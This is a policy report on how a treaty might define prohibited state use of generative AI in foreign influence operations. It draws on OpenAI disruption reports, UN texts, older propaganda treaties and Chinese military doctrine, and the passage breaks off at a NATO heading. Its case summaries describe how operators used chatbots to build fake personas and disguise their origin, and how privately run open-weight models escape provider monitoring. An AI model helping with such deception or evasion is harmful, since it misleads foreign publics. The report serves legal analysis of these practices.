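# Defining prohibited state use of AI for influence operations in treaty language

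## What a treaty definition of AI-enabled foreign influence has to settle

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a foreign audience believes or does, for a political purpose. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described one, named Dark Clark, that Russian operators had run across Latin America with some help from ChatGPT. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators claimed in internal memos to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested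 banning entry to people who profess support for Bandera.

Few governments would defend this in public, but it is harder to define exactly what was wrong with it, because trying to influence foreigners is ordinary statecraft. Embassies brief journalists, state broadcasters present their government's views in thirty languages, and foreign ministries fund scholarships to build goodwill. No state will agree to give up all of these activities, so a ban has to specify which part of foreign influence it prohibits.

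Governments have so far agreed to express concern about covert information campaigns, but no treaty in force lists the AI-enabled campaigns that a state may not run abroad. In July 2025, a working group open to every UN member adopted by consensus the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025). In this report, states noted a “worrying increase” in states' malicious use of covert information campaigns to influence “the processes, systems and overall stability of another State”. The report also says that generative AI models have lowered the barriers to malicious activity, including deep fakes, but it does not define a covert information campaign.

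### The basic terms

An operation is covert when the audience does not know which state is behind it, and open when the state puts its name to the message. Much of the European discussion starts from this difference. In the Council of Europe's *Feasibility study on the possible elaboration of a legal instrument* (2026), a committee of experts treats diplomacy, lobbying, public communication and cultural exchange as legitimate influence if they are open and lawful, and says conduct becomes interference when it is “manipulative, deceptive, coercive or covert”. Because any one of these is enough, the description covers a truthful message from a hidden sender as well as a manipulative message from an open one. The experts said they were not offering legal definitions, and reported that the Council's member states do not share a uniform understanding of the subject. Russia, China and the United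 States did not attend their meetings.

Propaganda is one-sided political persuasion, which may be open and may be true. Council of Europe standards define disinformation more narrowly, as verifiably false or misleading information that someone deliberately creates and spreads, either to cause harm or to gain money or political advantage by deceiving the public. A person who passes on the same falsehood without meaning harm spreads misinformation. The EU prefers the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), which focuses on behaviour. It covers manipulative, intentional and coordinated activity by foreign actors or their proxies, most of which is not illegal.

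Falsehood and manipulation occur separately more often than the everyday use of these words suggests. In June 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts, probably Chinese in origin, that had produced comments and images claiming that new AI data centres were raising electricity prices for average American families. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* treats the underlying argument as a legitimate debate, and an American who posted the same comment would be taking part in politics. If the campaign was wrong, it was because of who was speaking and because they pretended to be someone else.

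A proxy is a person or firm outside the government that acts for a state, knowingly or not. For example, Dark Clark included a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, that recruited people in Latin America to do its research. OpenAI found that these employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation" (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). A definition that holds operators responsible for what their unwitting staff do should not make the staff offenders. The Council of Europe experts wanted "clear and strictly defined legal criteria" before anyone calls a domestic actor the proxy of a foreign power.

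Three kinds of rule can govern AI-enabled foreign influence, and they differ in legal force. A treaty obligation binds the states that join the treaty. Customary law binds states generally and grows out of what they consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. A voluntary norm, in the UN talks on cyber security, is a standard of responsible behaviour with no legal force. States have accepted eleven such norms, and in the United Nations report they repeated that norms do not replace or alter their binding obligations. A state that ignores a norm invites criticism, while one that breaks a treaty or a customary rule owes the injured state a legal duty to stop and to make good the damage.

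The most relevant customary rule is non-intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another in matters the other is free to decide for itself. Wheatley, in *Cyber Operations Targeting Democracy*, traces the rule to the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel in 1758. Wheatley defines coercion as trying to leave the target state no choice but to act as the outside power wishes, and argues that propaganda can qualify if it undermines the target's system of political decision-making. Other lawyers are less sure that deceiving voters amounts to coercing their state. *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, and the Rule of Prohibited Intervention* argues for a reading of the rule better suited to covert deception, but concedes that coercion is an “ill-defined concept”. Treaty drafters can therefore start from the customary rule, but they will have to work out most of the definition themselves.

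Attribution can mean technical attribution, which identifies who carried out an operation, or legal attribution, which determines whether a state is legally responsible for it. In the Dark Clark case, Antoniuk reports, OpenAI found operators who wrote in Russian and appeared to be in Russia. It also saw signs of a link to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, the reported successor to the influence networks of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, but did not name a specific actor. Even if OpenAI had named La Compania with certainty, that would not have established whether the Russian state directed the organisation. Verification is broader than either kind of attribution and covers all the procedures treaty parties use to judge whether the others are complying.

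### What generative AI does in an operation

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or sound on request. Influence campaigns use it most often for writing and translation. The operator types an instruction in one language and receives a post, an article or a batch of comments in another. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and reports that AI helped produce more text with fewer language mistakes than the human staff could have managed alone. Later operators also used it to disguise their origin. A group in Russia that promoted a sham think tank, the International Burke Institute, told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

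The same tools help operators maintain fictitious personas. A model can write a persona's name, biography and opinions, as well as replies that make the account look as if somebody reads it. In an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed together with Dark Clark, seven fictitious journalists placed almost 100 articles with small and mid-sized outlets. An operator linked to the pro-Russian Rybar network asked for seven tweets in one prompt, and investigators found six of them posted by six different accounts. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and the least viewed had 57. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to how many followers each account already had.

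Models also make pictures, imitate voices and help with forgeries. The Dark Clark operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and for scripts of audio recordings, some of which circulated widely enough to draw official denials.

Influence operators also use AI for office work. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, and the model refused. Some weeks later the user returned and asked for help with the wording of a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. In Dark Clark, most of the AI use NPR describes was for reports to superiors, and a minority was for generating fakes.

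Observers disagree somewhat about how much AI changes influence operations. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's view that the Russian and Iranian operations “closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age”, with some of the work made easier. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that AI did more than save the Iranians effort, because a few years ago they would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. Both views can be right. The operation in Peru is awkward for treaty drafters because its central deceit, pretending to be an education authority, did not need AI.

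### The elements of a prohibition

Any rule against foreign influence, however short, contains an answer to eight questions. Silence counts as an answer. Take this sample clause:

*A State shall not conceal its identity behind AI-generated personas in order to influence an election in another State.*

| Element | What the drafters have to decide | Answer in the sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Whose conduct counts: officials only, or also contractors and other proxies | “A State” |
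| Act | The conduct that is wrong in itself | “conceal its identity” |
| Means | Whether the rule depends on a particular tool or technique | “behind AI-generated personas” |
| Purpose | What the actor must be trying to achieve | “to influence an election” |
| Target | Whose people or institutions the rule protects | “in another State” |
| Threshold | How much scale, harm or effect makes the conduct a breach | None, so one fake account is enough |
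| Exceptions | Which otherwise forbidden conduct stays lawful | None, even in wartime |
| Proof | Who must show what, to whom, and with what evidence | Nothing |

The sample clause does not cover the trick on the Peruvian schools, which did not concern an election. Replacing "an election" with "public debate" would make the purpose broad enough, but the clause would still not cover the trick, because an impostor with a letterhead is not an AI-generated persona. Keeping "an election" but changing "AI-generated personas" to "false identities" would extend the clause to every election troll farm staffed by people, such as the one Prigozhin's employees ran against the United States in 2016.

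Other single changes in wording alter the clause's scope just as much. If “speak through” replaces “conceal its identity behind”, a state broadcaster that covers a foreign election with a clearly labelled AI newsreader would breach the clause. Adding a threshold such as “and thereby change the result” would make the clause almost impossible to apply, because nobody can show how people would have voted otherwise. Adding “or any person acting on its instructions” to the definition of the actor would extend the clause to hired firms. OpenAI thought the Iranian operation looked like the work of a commercial contractor, but could not identify the contractor or a client.

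Exceptions protect people as well as governments. The Council of Europe experts point out that an opinion does not lose the protection of the European Convention on Human Rights merely because it echoes a hostile state's narrative. Without such exceptions, a government could use a loosely worded treaty to silence its own critics by calling them foreign proxies.

### Two tests for any wording

Two tests apply to every choice in the table. The agreement test is whether rival states would accept the wording. The proof test is whether a breach could be proved to a government or tribunal that trusts neither the accuser nor the accused.

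The proof test is harder to meet than the number of published cases suggests. Much of what outsiders know about AI in these operations comes from a few companies' records of their own customers. In the Chinese case, OpenAI matched some of the user's claims, including a rare hashtag, to real posts. But it wrote that it could not “prove or disprove” all of them, because social media platforms held some of the evidence and some of the events happened offline. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quoted a denial that began “I'm not familiar with what you mentioned”. A diplomat from an uninvolved country, without access to the chat records, would have to weigh a company's word against a denial.

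A sceptical diplomat could also question OpenAI's impartiality as a source. The company describes its mission as building "democratic AI" and lists among its tasks the disruption of attempts by "authoritarian regimes" to misuse the technology, which a Chinese delegate would call taking sides. Its record also includes operations from elsewhere, such as one by an Israeli firm in 2024. Partiality would not make the evidence false, but it would give a sceptic a reason to want more. Operators' own reports are also weaker evidence than they look. The Dark Clark team, for example, took credit for events it had nothing to do with.

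Any one company also sees only part of an operation. Operators typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out the work, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). Some may not need a company's service at all, because anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it privately, where its maker cannot monitor it. The Chinese user's reports referred to locally installed copies of two such models, DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI could not confirm that claim, which illustrates how hard it is for a company to verify private use.

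The two tests conflict because wording that states will readily accept tends to make breaches hard to prove. States accepted the phrase “malicious use” in the UN text because no government thinks its own campaigns are malicious, but for the same reason nobody could prove a breach. A rule against operating social media accounts under a false nationality would be far easier to check against a platform's records. But it would prohibit something intelligence services want to keep doing, and their governments would know when they signed what they were giving up.

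To convince a sceptic that a state had broken the treaty, inspectors would want platform data, AI companies' logs and perhaps the contracts between a ministry and its public relations firms. Giving inspectors access to any of these makes cheating riskier but also makes joining the treaty less attractive. An accuser also takes a risk, because showing how it traced an operation may teach the operators how to avoid being traced next time.

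Rival governments also disagree about what the danger is. Russian and Chinese diplomats use “information security” to include protection against harmful content as well as against attacks on computer systems. Western governments and human-rights lawyers would see a prohibition broad enough to cover such content as a licence for censorship, and a third party would have to judge which ideas are harmful. If the treaty prohibited only concealment, the third party could examine facts such as who paid and who posted, but the treaty would not cover the open foreign broadcasting that Russia and China also regard as a threat.

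## Take stock of the texts states have already agreed or proposed

Rival governments have been writing together about the security of information technology since 1998, when the UN General Assembly took up the subject, though they disagree about the danger. Small Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) did most of the early drafting. From 2019, Open-Ended Working Groups (OEWGs), which any UN member could join, also negotiated reports. These bodies worked by consensus, so a phrase survived only if no participating government blocked it. Treaty drafters can therefore draw on these reports for wording that the United States, Russia and China have all tolerated at least once.

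### How covert campaigns entered the UN reports

Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe (2026), in *Existing and potential threats*, trace the subject to the first Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discussed the spread of disruptive online content but failed to agree on a report in 2004. The 2015 group, with experts from twenty states including China, Russia and the United States, did reach agreement. Its list of threats in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) covers military uses of technology, attacks on critical infrastructure and terrorism, but not campaigns to sway opinion.

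Six years later, experts from 25 states added the missing subject when they expressed concern, in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), about covert information campaigns that use information and communications technologies (ICTs). The second working group later reused the sentence in paragraph 22 of the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), which UN members adopted in July 2025.

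Read as a draft prohibition, paragraph 22 specifies the actor but leaves most other elements open. The actor is a state, with no mention of contractors or other proxies. The campaign must aim “to influence the processes, systems and overall stability of another State”. “Processes” could include customs inspections as well as elections, and “systems” could mean computers or a system of government. “Stability” is even broader. A government that equates stability with its own survival could apply the word to a secretly funded newspaper that reports accurately on official corruption. The sentence requires an aim to influence but no result, so it sets no threshold of harm.

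The most useful word in the paragraph is "covert", because it excludes embassies and labelled broadcasters. However, states did not specify what has to be hidden, which could be the sponsor, the payment, or the fact that fifty accounts have one operator. It is also unclear whether a Russian-funded site counts as covert if its home page doesn't name its owner but anyone can find the name in a company register.

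In 2025 states also recorded two points that the 2021 experts had not included. They mentioned states "in transitional phases or emerging from armed conflicts" as targets, and they expressed particular concern about malicious activity aimed at "interfering in the internal affairs of States", a phrase with a long history in Russian, Chinese and non-aligned diplomacy.

The report turns to AI four paragraphs later, in paragraph 26, which begins by stating that technologies are neutral in themselves and that AI expands development opportunities, and only then warns about deep fakes. The report attributes most of its concerns to "States", but it introduces this warning with "It was also noted", which leaves open how many governments held the view. No sentence connects the deep fakes in paragraph 26 to the covert campaigns in paragraph 22, so a drafter who wants a rule on AI-enabled influence operations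 has to make that connection without agreed language.

The negotiating history helps explain the caution. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, China, Russia and a group of like-minded states objected that discussing AI would exceed the working group's mandate. By the last sessions, delegates had moved from calling AI a threat multiplier to calling it a neutral technology with good and bad uses. Russia, Iran, Syria, Switzerland and Pakistan all complained about disinformation in the early sessions, and Britain, Canada, Japan, the EU and Brazil later warned of interference in elections. They disagreed over the scope of disinformation, and the final report covers information manipulation only in “narrow and carefully bounded terms”.

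They also left attribution out. Some delegations wanted the report to mention the blurred lines between state and criminal actors, while Russia, China and Cuba resisted wording that might imply a state's responsibility. Persi Paoli and colleagues found that delegates often avoided such disputes by discussing effects, such as disrupted hospitals, rather than who had caused them. That method works less well for influence operations, because a covert campaign's effect on public opinion is harder to see than a hospital closure and is usually itself in dispute.

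### What the eleven norms could still do

Paragraphs 22 and 26 are both in the report's chapter on threats. That chapter's only recommendation is that states continue discussing threats and possible responses in the working group's permanent successor, now called the Global Mechanism. The norms are in a separate chapter, and their text dates from 2015. *Rules, Norms and Principles* (2026), from the UN's disarmament institute, UNIDIR, describes the talks that produced them as the most influential multilateral negotiations on how states should use ICTs.

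None of the eleven norms prohibits a covert information campaign. Only three are worded as things states "should not" do. Norm (c) concerns the use of a state's territory, norm (f) concerns critical infrastructure, and norm (k) protects the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents. The others cover cooperation between states, respect for human rights, protection of a state's own infrastructure, supply chain security and the reporting of software vulnerabilities. States have also repeated since 2015 that norms do not limit or prohibit conduct that international law otherwise allows. A government accused of running troll accounts can therefore answer that it broke no norm and that breaking one would not have been illegal.

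Three norms are still useful to a drafter. Under norm (b), a state that suffers an ICT incident should consider all relevant information before it blames anyone. In 2021, United Nations experts said this includes the incident's technical attributes, scope, scale and impact, the wider context, and the results of consultations between the states concerned, with “substantiated facts” in support. This is an agreed outline of a case file, which a treaty could make compulsory. The weakness is that the experts did not say whether “incident” covers a network of fake accounts that does not break into any system.

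Under norm (c), states should not knowingly let their territory be used for "internationally wrongful acts using ICTs". The 2021 guidance says that the affected state should notify the state where the activity originates, which should acknowledge receipt and take reasonable steps within its capacity. Acknowledging a notice does not concede the claim, and governments are not expected to monitor everything on their networks. This procedure would suit cases involving hired firms that run influence operations, because the victim would not have to prove that the host government was the client. But the norm applies only to acts that are already wrongful. As long as the legal status of covert campaigns is unclear, a host government can reply that there is no wrongful act to stop. If a treaty prohibited such campaigns, norm (c) would clearly apply to some of them, although the treaty would still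 need to say when a private firm's campaign counts as wrongful.

Norm (f) asks states not to damage critical infrastructure or impair its operation. The 2021 experts listed "electoral processes" as an example of such infrastructure, and each state may designate its own. The attacks on Moldova's voter-registration system during the 2024 presidential election, which the Moldovan delegation reported to the working group, fit the norm well. A synthetic voice that tells voters the wrong polling date is a harder case, though it arguably impairs the use of an electoral process. A fake persona that argues for one candidate doesn't impair the election, which still runs as planned. The experts also listed education, but the Peruvian schools that the Dark Clark operators tricked could still teach.

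A drafter could try to stretch norm (f) by treating public debate as critical infrastructure. Each government decides what counts as critical, so some would designate their state media or their whole “information space” and treat foreign criticism as an attack on it. The norm also applies only to activity “contrary to its obligations under international law”, so it is circular in the same way as norm (c).

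The 2025 chapter on international law uses firmer language. States reaffirmed that the ban on intervening “directly or indirectly in the internal affairs of another State” also applies to their use of ICTs. This restates a binding rule. But states did not say that the campaigns in paragraph 22 violate it, and whether they do depends on the disputed test of coercion. States also left room for new treaty obligations “if appropriate”, after considering whether existing law has gaps.

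### The 1936 Broadcasting Convention

States have once before written a binding treaty about propaganda through a new technology. Twenty-eight governments concluded it in Geneva in September 1936, and it entered into force in April 1938. Under the *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1937), which the League of Nations published, the parties accepted the following duties:

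- Article 1: to prohibit, and stop without delay, broadcasts from their territory that harm good international understanding by inciting people anywhere to act against the internal order or security of another party.
- Article 2: to ensure that stations do not incite war against another party, or acts likely to lead to war.
- Article 3: to stop broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements that the people responsible know, or ought to know, are incorrect. Stations must also correct such errors as soon as possible, even if the mistake comes to light later.
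- Article 4: to ensure, especially in a crisis, that stations verify information about international relations before they broadcast it.
- Article 5: to supply one another, on request, with material that helps foreign listeners understand their country.
- Article 6: to issue instructions to government stations and write suitable clauses into the charters and licences of independent ones.
- Article 7: to take disputes that diplomacy cannot settle to arbitration or to a court. The parties may first agree to ask the League's committee on intellectual cooperation for help.

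The remaining articles cover matters such as ratification, colonies and withdrawal, for which a party had to give one year's notice.

Article 1 prohibits incitement even when the broadcast is true, while Article 3 prohibits false statements, whether deliberate or careless. Viscount Cranborne, who signed for Britain, told Parliament in 1937 that the convention did not prohibit broadcasts in foreign languages. According to Hansard (1937), the parliamentary record, he read the articles on accuracy as barring false statements of fact but preserving the right to make propaganda. That interpretation let Britain join without giving up counter-propaganda, but it also left one-sided and selective broadcasting outside those articles.

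The articles do not require a station to name its sponsor, and a hidden sponsor who broadcast accurate news would have broken no rule. Their rule on responsibility is more useful today. A party answers for every station on its territory, whoever owns it, so a complainant must locate the transmitter but need not prove that a ministry gave the orders. The modern equivalent would be a duty to close down influence operations run from a state's own territory, which would be close to a legally binding version of norm (c).

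Most of the states that caused the greatest concern in 1936 stayed out of the broadcasting convention. Germany, Italy and Japan are not among its 28 signatories, nor is the United States. Italy had taken a prominent part in the conference before withdrawing its delegation, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936). The Soviet Union signed with reservations. Some signatories also kept the option of acting on their own. Belgium declared that the convention did not affect any right to jam improper transmissions, and Spain reserved the right to stop hostile propaganda "by all possible means" if the agreed procedure was too slow.

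The United Nations' official record of parties to the *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* shows that the Soviet Union did not ratify until the early 1980s. It then rejected compulsory dispute settlement under Article 7 and claimed the right to take “any measures” to protect its interests. Hungary, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Mongolia and Afghanistan joined soon afterwards and also refused to be bound by Article 7. Britain objected that the Soviet declaration was incompatible with the treaty's purpose if it was meant to change the treaty's legal effect.

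Four Western-aligned states left in the same period: the Netherlands in 1982, France in 1984, and Australia and the United Kingdom in 1985. The dates do not quite fit a response to the Soviet bloc's arrival, because the Dutch denunciation came eighteen days before the UN received the Soviet ratification. Only France has a recorded reason for leaving, which was that its broadcasting law of July 1982 did not appear compatible with the convention. That law ended the state's monopoly on broadcasting, and a government with many independent stations would find it harder to enforce the promises in Articles 1, 3 and 6. Britain's motives are less clear. Two months before it left, a minister complained in Parliament about Soviet jamming of the BBC (Hansard, 1985), but he did not present this as a reason for leaving.

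The convention remains in force with Russia as a party, and Liberia joined as recently as 2005. It would be difficult to apply to AI-written posts because its duties concern transmissions and stations, but it still shows the risk of broad coverage. Making governments responsible for everything said on their territory makes violations easier to prove, but states with a free press may be unable to comply.

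### Correction, war propaganda and hostile propaganda

The Convention on the International Right of Correction, which the UN opened for signature in 1953, contains no ban. A state that considers a foreign news dispatch false or distorted, and harmful to its foreign relations or national dignity, may send its own version to any state party where the dispatch appeared. The receiving government has five days to release that version to news agencies and correspondents on its territory, whatever it thinks of the facts, but newspapers don't have to print it. If the government doesn't release it, the UN Secretary-General can publicise the correction instead.

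Under this design, nobody has to rule on what is true, and editors keep their freedom. However, a lying government gets the same right of reply as an honest one. The design is also less useful against covert operations because it assumes a real news agency and a real correspondent. Under the convention's definitions, a correspondent working abroad carries a passport or similar document, which the seven fictitious journalists in the Iranian operation did not have. A reply to one article also does little to counter thousands of AI-generated comments. Fewer than twenty states have joined the convention, including France but not Russia, China or the United States.

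The first paragraph of Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), adopted in 1966, reads: “Any propaganda for war shall be prohibited by law.” The second requires laws against advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. More than 170 states are parties to the covenant. In 1983 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, interpreted the first paragraph as covering propaganda that threatens or results in aggression or a breach of the peace contrary to the UN Charter. The committee exempted advocacy of self-defence and added that states should themselves refrain from the propaganda they must outlaw.

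Some states resisted even this narrow prohibition. The United States joined on condition that Article 20 would not require it to restrict speech that its constitution protects, and Britain and the Nordic countries also entered reservations. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. The article would cover an AI-generated video that urges an attack on a neighbour, but most of the operations that companies expose concern elections, aid budgets or a politician's reputation.

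Free-speech specialists would resist extending it. The OSCE, a security organisation whose members include Russia and the United States, has a representative on freedom of the media, whose office warned that propaganda is too broad and vague a term, and too close to political speech, for a blanket prohibition to be lawful. The office's *Propaganda and Freedom of the Media* (2015) separates propaganda for war and hatred, which demands legal action, from all other kinds, which may violate journalistic standards without breaking international law. A covert campaign about electricity prices would be one of the other kinds. A treaty could still prohibit the covert state conduct behind such a campaign, but the prohibition would need a basis other than the campaign's content.

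The General Assembly attempted a wider rule in 1981, in its Declaration on the Inadmissibility of Intervention and Interference in the Internal Affairs of States. The declaration includes a duty to abstain from “any defamatory campaign, vilification or hostile propaganda” that serves to intervene or interfere in another state's affairs. It also gives states a right and a duty to combat false or distorted news that could be interpreted as interference. The Assembly adopted it by 120 votes to 22, with 6 abstentions, and the United States and most of its Western allies voted against it. As an Assembly resolution, the declaration is not binding.

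The 1981 wording covers both open and covert campaigns, and neither “hostile” nor “defamatory” requires falsehood. A foreign broadcaster's accurate investigation of a president's finances could be both hostile and defamatory. Unlike many later texts, the declaration covers propaganda only if its purpose is to intervene or interfere. But if “interfere” simply means trying to affect another country's politics, most political broadcasting has that purpose.

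An older declaration, adopted in 1965 by 109 votes to none, with one abstention, condemns intervention in general terms and does not mention propaganda. States recalled it in a document of the first OEWG that the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces. Western governments could support the principle of non-intervention, but many opposed a list of prohibited speech.

### The Russian and Chinese proposals

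Russia and China have since put forward texts that start from a state's right to protect its own information space. In 2009 the six governments then in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan) signed a binding agreement on international information security. The threats it lists include the spread of information harmful to other states' political and social systems and to their spiritual, moral and cultural environment. Its definition of information war includes the mass psychological manipulation of a population to destabilise society and the state.

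Supporters can reasonably say that this describes what Western governments now fear from Russian operations. But the first item is too broad, because harm to a “moral and cultural environment” can occur without deception or a hidden sponsor, and a court could not measure it. A documentary about gay rights or a sermon from a banned church would qualify if the government concerned called it harmful.

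The same six states submitted an international code of conduct for information security to the UN in 2015. Its signatories would pledge not to use ICTs to interfere in other states' internal affairs or “with the aim of undermining their political, economic and social stability”. A 2011 version had also called for cooperation to curb information that undermines other countries' stability or their spiritual and cultural environment. By 2015 the sponsors had replaced that passage with one about information that inflames ethnic, racial or religious hatred, but kept a reference to information that incites “separatism or extremism”. Human-rights groups objected that governments use such labels against peaceful opponents. The GGEs of 2015 and 2021 noted the proposal, which in UN usage means acknowledging it without endorsing it.

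Even so, the code and paragraph 22 both protect another state's stability and describe the offending state as aiming at it. Western governments did not accept the code, but they accepted the 2021 sentence about stability, in which "covert" and "malicious" limit the kind of campaign. This is modest evidence, though not proof, that limiting a shared concern to covert campaigns can make it acceptable to both camps, since states agree more readily to a complaint than to a rule.

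Russia has also proposed a full treaty. Its draft convention on international information security, published in 2011, adapts the 1981 language and asks states to refrain from hostile propaganda used to interfere in other states' affairs. It also repeats the idea that states have a right and duty to act against false or distorted messages. In 2023, Russia and a few co-sponsors, including Belarus, Nicaragua and Syria, circulated an updated concept for a UN convention. Russia sees a binding treaty as a way to close a gap left by voluntary norms. Western governments have generally answered that existing law already applies and that such a treaty could legitimise control of speech.

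China's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, comes closest to the subject of this report. It opposes using AI for “manipulating public opinion, spreading disinformation, intervening in other countries' internal affairs”. No agreed UN text covers the technology, the technique and the foreign target in one sentence, as this one does. However, the initiative has no legal force, does not define manipulation and is not limited to campaigns whose sponsor is hidden. If Chinese officials did use AI to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi that OpenAI described, they acted against their own government's stated position. A negotiator could quote the sentence to the Chinese government, which might reply that it was written with American technology companies and broadcasters in mind.

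### Phrases a drafter could reuse

Some of the phrases below come from texts that most governments would not accept as a whole.

| Phrase | Source | Binding? | Who accepted it | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| “covert information campaigns” | United Nations experts, 2021; United Nations working group, 2025 | No | Experts from 25 states, then UN members by consensus | What must be hidden, and from whom |
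| “directly or indirectly in the internal affairs of another State” | United Nations working group, 2025 | The report is not, but the rule it restates is | UN members by consensus | Whether deceiving the public is intervention |
| “knowingly allow their territory to be used” | Norm (c), United Nations experts, 2015 | No | Experts from 20 states; the General Assembly then endorsed the norms as guidance | Which influence operations are wrongful |
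| “is or ought to be known” | Article 3, League of Nations convention, 1936 | Yes, for its parties | 28 original governments; Russia is a party, while Britain, France, Australia and the Netherlands have left | How much checking a speaker owes |
| “false or distorted” | Right of Correction convention, 1953 | Yes, for its parties | Fewer than twenty states | When a true but selective report is distorted |
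| “propaganda for war” | ICCPR, Article 20 | Yes, subject to reservations | More than 170 states; China has only signed | Propaganda, and how close the link to war must be |
| “hostile propaganda” | General Assembly declaration, 1981; adapted in Russia's 2011 draft | No | 120 states for, 22 against, 6 abstaining | Hostility, and whether true or open speech counts |
| Mass psychological manipulation (paraphrase) | Shanghai Cooperation Organisation agreement, 2009 | Yes, for its parties | Six original signatories | Where persuasion becomes manipulation |
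| “undermining their political, economic and social stability” | Code of conduct, 2015 | No, a proposal | Six sponsors | Stability, and whether criticism can undermine it |
| “manipulating public opinion” | China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | No | China, as its own policy | Manipulation, and whether open broadcasting counts |

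## Find out what governments would have to give up

Governments seldom give up a tool they value unless a rival gives up something that matters more to them. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy intermediate-range missiles that both had spent heavily on, because each wanted the other's gone. A treaty on influence operations would need a similar bargain, so its drafters must know which operations each government values. An obvious source is military doctrine, the official guidance on how armed forces should operate. But commentators also use "doctrine" for officers' essays and research papers, which may contradict official policy or propose things it doesn't yet include.

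### China

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), practise what they call the “three warfares”. Public opinion warfare uses the media to win support at home and abroad, psychological warfare aims to weaken an opponent's will, and legal warfare uses legal arguments to justify China's actions and discredit its opponents'. The terms entered official use in 2003, when the PLA's Political Work Guidelines were revised, as Mattis explains in *China’s ‘Three Warfares’ in Perspective* (2018). *The PLA’s Latest Strategic Thinking on the Three Warfares*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes their use “in peacetime and wartime alike” and gives the example of Beijing's efforts to delegitimise the South China Sea arbitration that went against it.

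Much of this work is done openly. Legal warfare almost has to be, because a legal claim needs a known claimant. A treaty that prohibited only covert operations would leave China free to argue its case through diplomats and state media, so China should find it easier to sign.

Chinese military texts differ in how much authority they carry. The 2003 guidelines are official. The *Science of Military Strategy*, which foreign analysts quote more often, is a textbook that the PLA's National Defense University wrote and last revised in August 2020. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's research centre on the Chinese military, published an English translation as *2020 Science of Military Strategy* and calls the book a “capstone document” on current strategy. The Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook* recommends it as a guide to what PLA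 officers learn. The book is good evidence of how the PLA thinks, but it isn't an order. The institute used an automated translation engine, so a negotiator should not rest an argument on a single English word. The PLA issued a formal outline for joint operations on a trial basis in 2020 but has not published the text.

Most discussion of cognitive domain operations is in less authoritative writing. RAND's *Cognitive Domain Operations* (2019), published in full by the Jamestown Foundation, describes the concept as a successor to psychological warfare that covers everything “from peacetime public opinion to wartime decision-making”. It gives the goal as “mind superiority”, meaning the power to shape or even control how an enemy thinks. One of its sources is a 2017 newspaper article by Zeng Huafeng, a theorist at a PLA university. The official Academy of Military Sciences has since published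 a work that lists eight characteristics of these operations. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, which describes that work, traces the idea of a cognitive domain to a 2001 Pentagon report to the US Congress. A Chinese diplomat could therefore respond to complaints about the concept by pointing to its American origin.

AI matters to the PLA for much more than propaganda. RAND (2026) describes it as central to "intelligentization", Xi Jinping's programme for building AI into military operations and strategy. The 2020 textbook's editors cited this shift as a reason for revising it. In influence work, PLA writers expect the most from deepfakes and machine translation. The Diplomat (2024) reports a growing hope among them that these tools could help China "win without fighting", but doubts that operations in the cognitive domain could win a war. That doubt should not much reassure a government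 worried about an election, since even an operation that couldn't win a war can swing a close vote.

Prohibiting the tools themselves would be hard because they have other uses. *Cognitive Domain Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith, 2024) reports that PLA institutions study translation to support influence operations, but also to work with the Russian military and to follow American policy debates on social media. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the PLA wants AI to process large volumes of open-source data for strategic decisions. China would not give up either capability for a treaty on propaganda.

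The more alarming Chinese concepts may also be further from use than they sound. An analyst who read the military-theory essays that *PLA Daily* published in 2023 and 2024 wrote in War on the Rocks that they discussed AI mostly for practical purposes such as situational awareness and unmanned weapons. When the essays discussed cognitive operations, they mainly meant mass persuasion. Manipulating an enemy's senior leaders directly remained "largely theoretical". This is mixed news for a drafter, because mass persuasion is what a treaty would try to limit.

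### NATO

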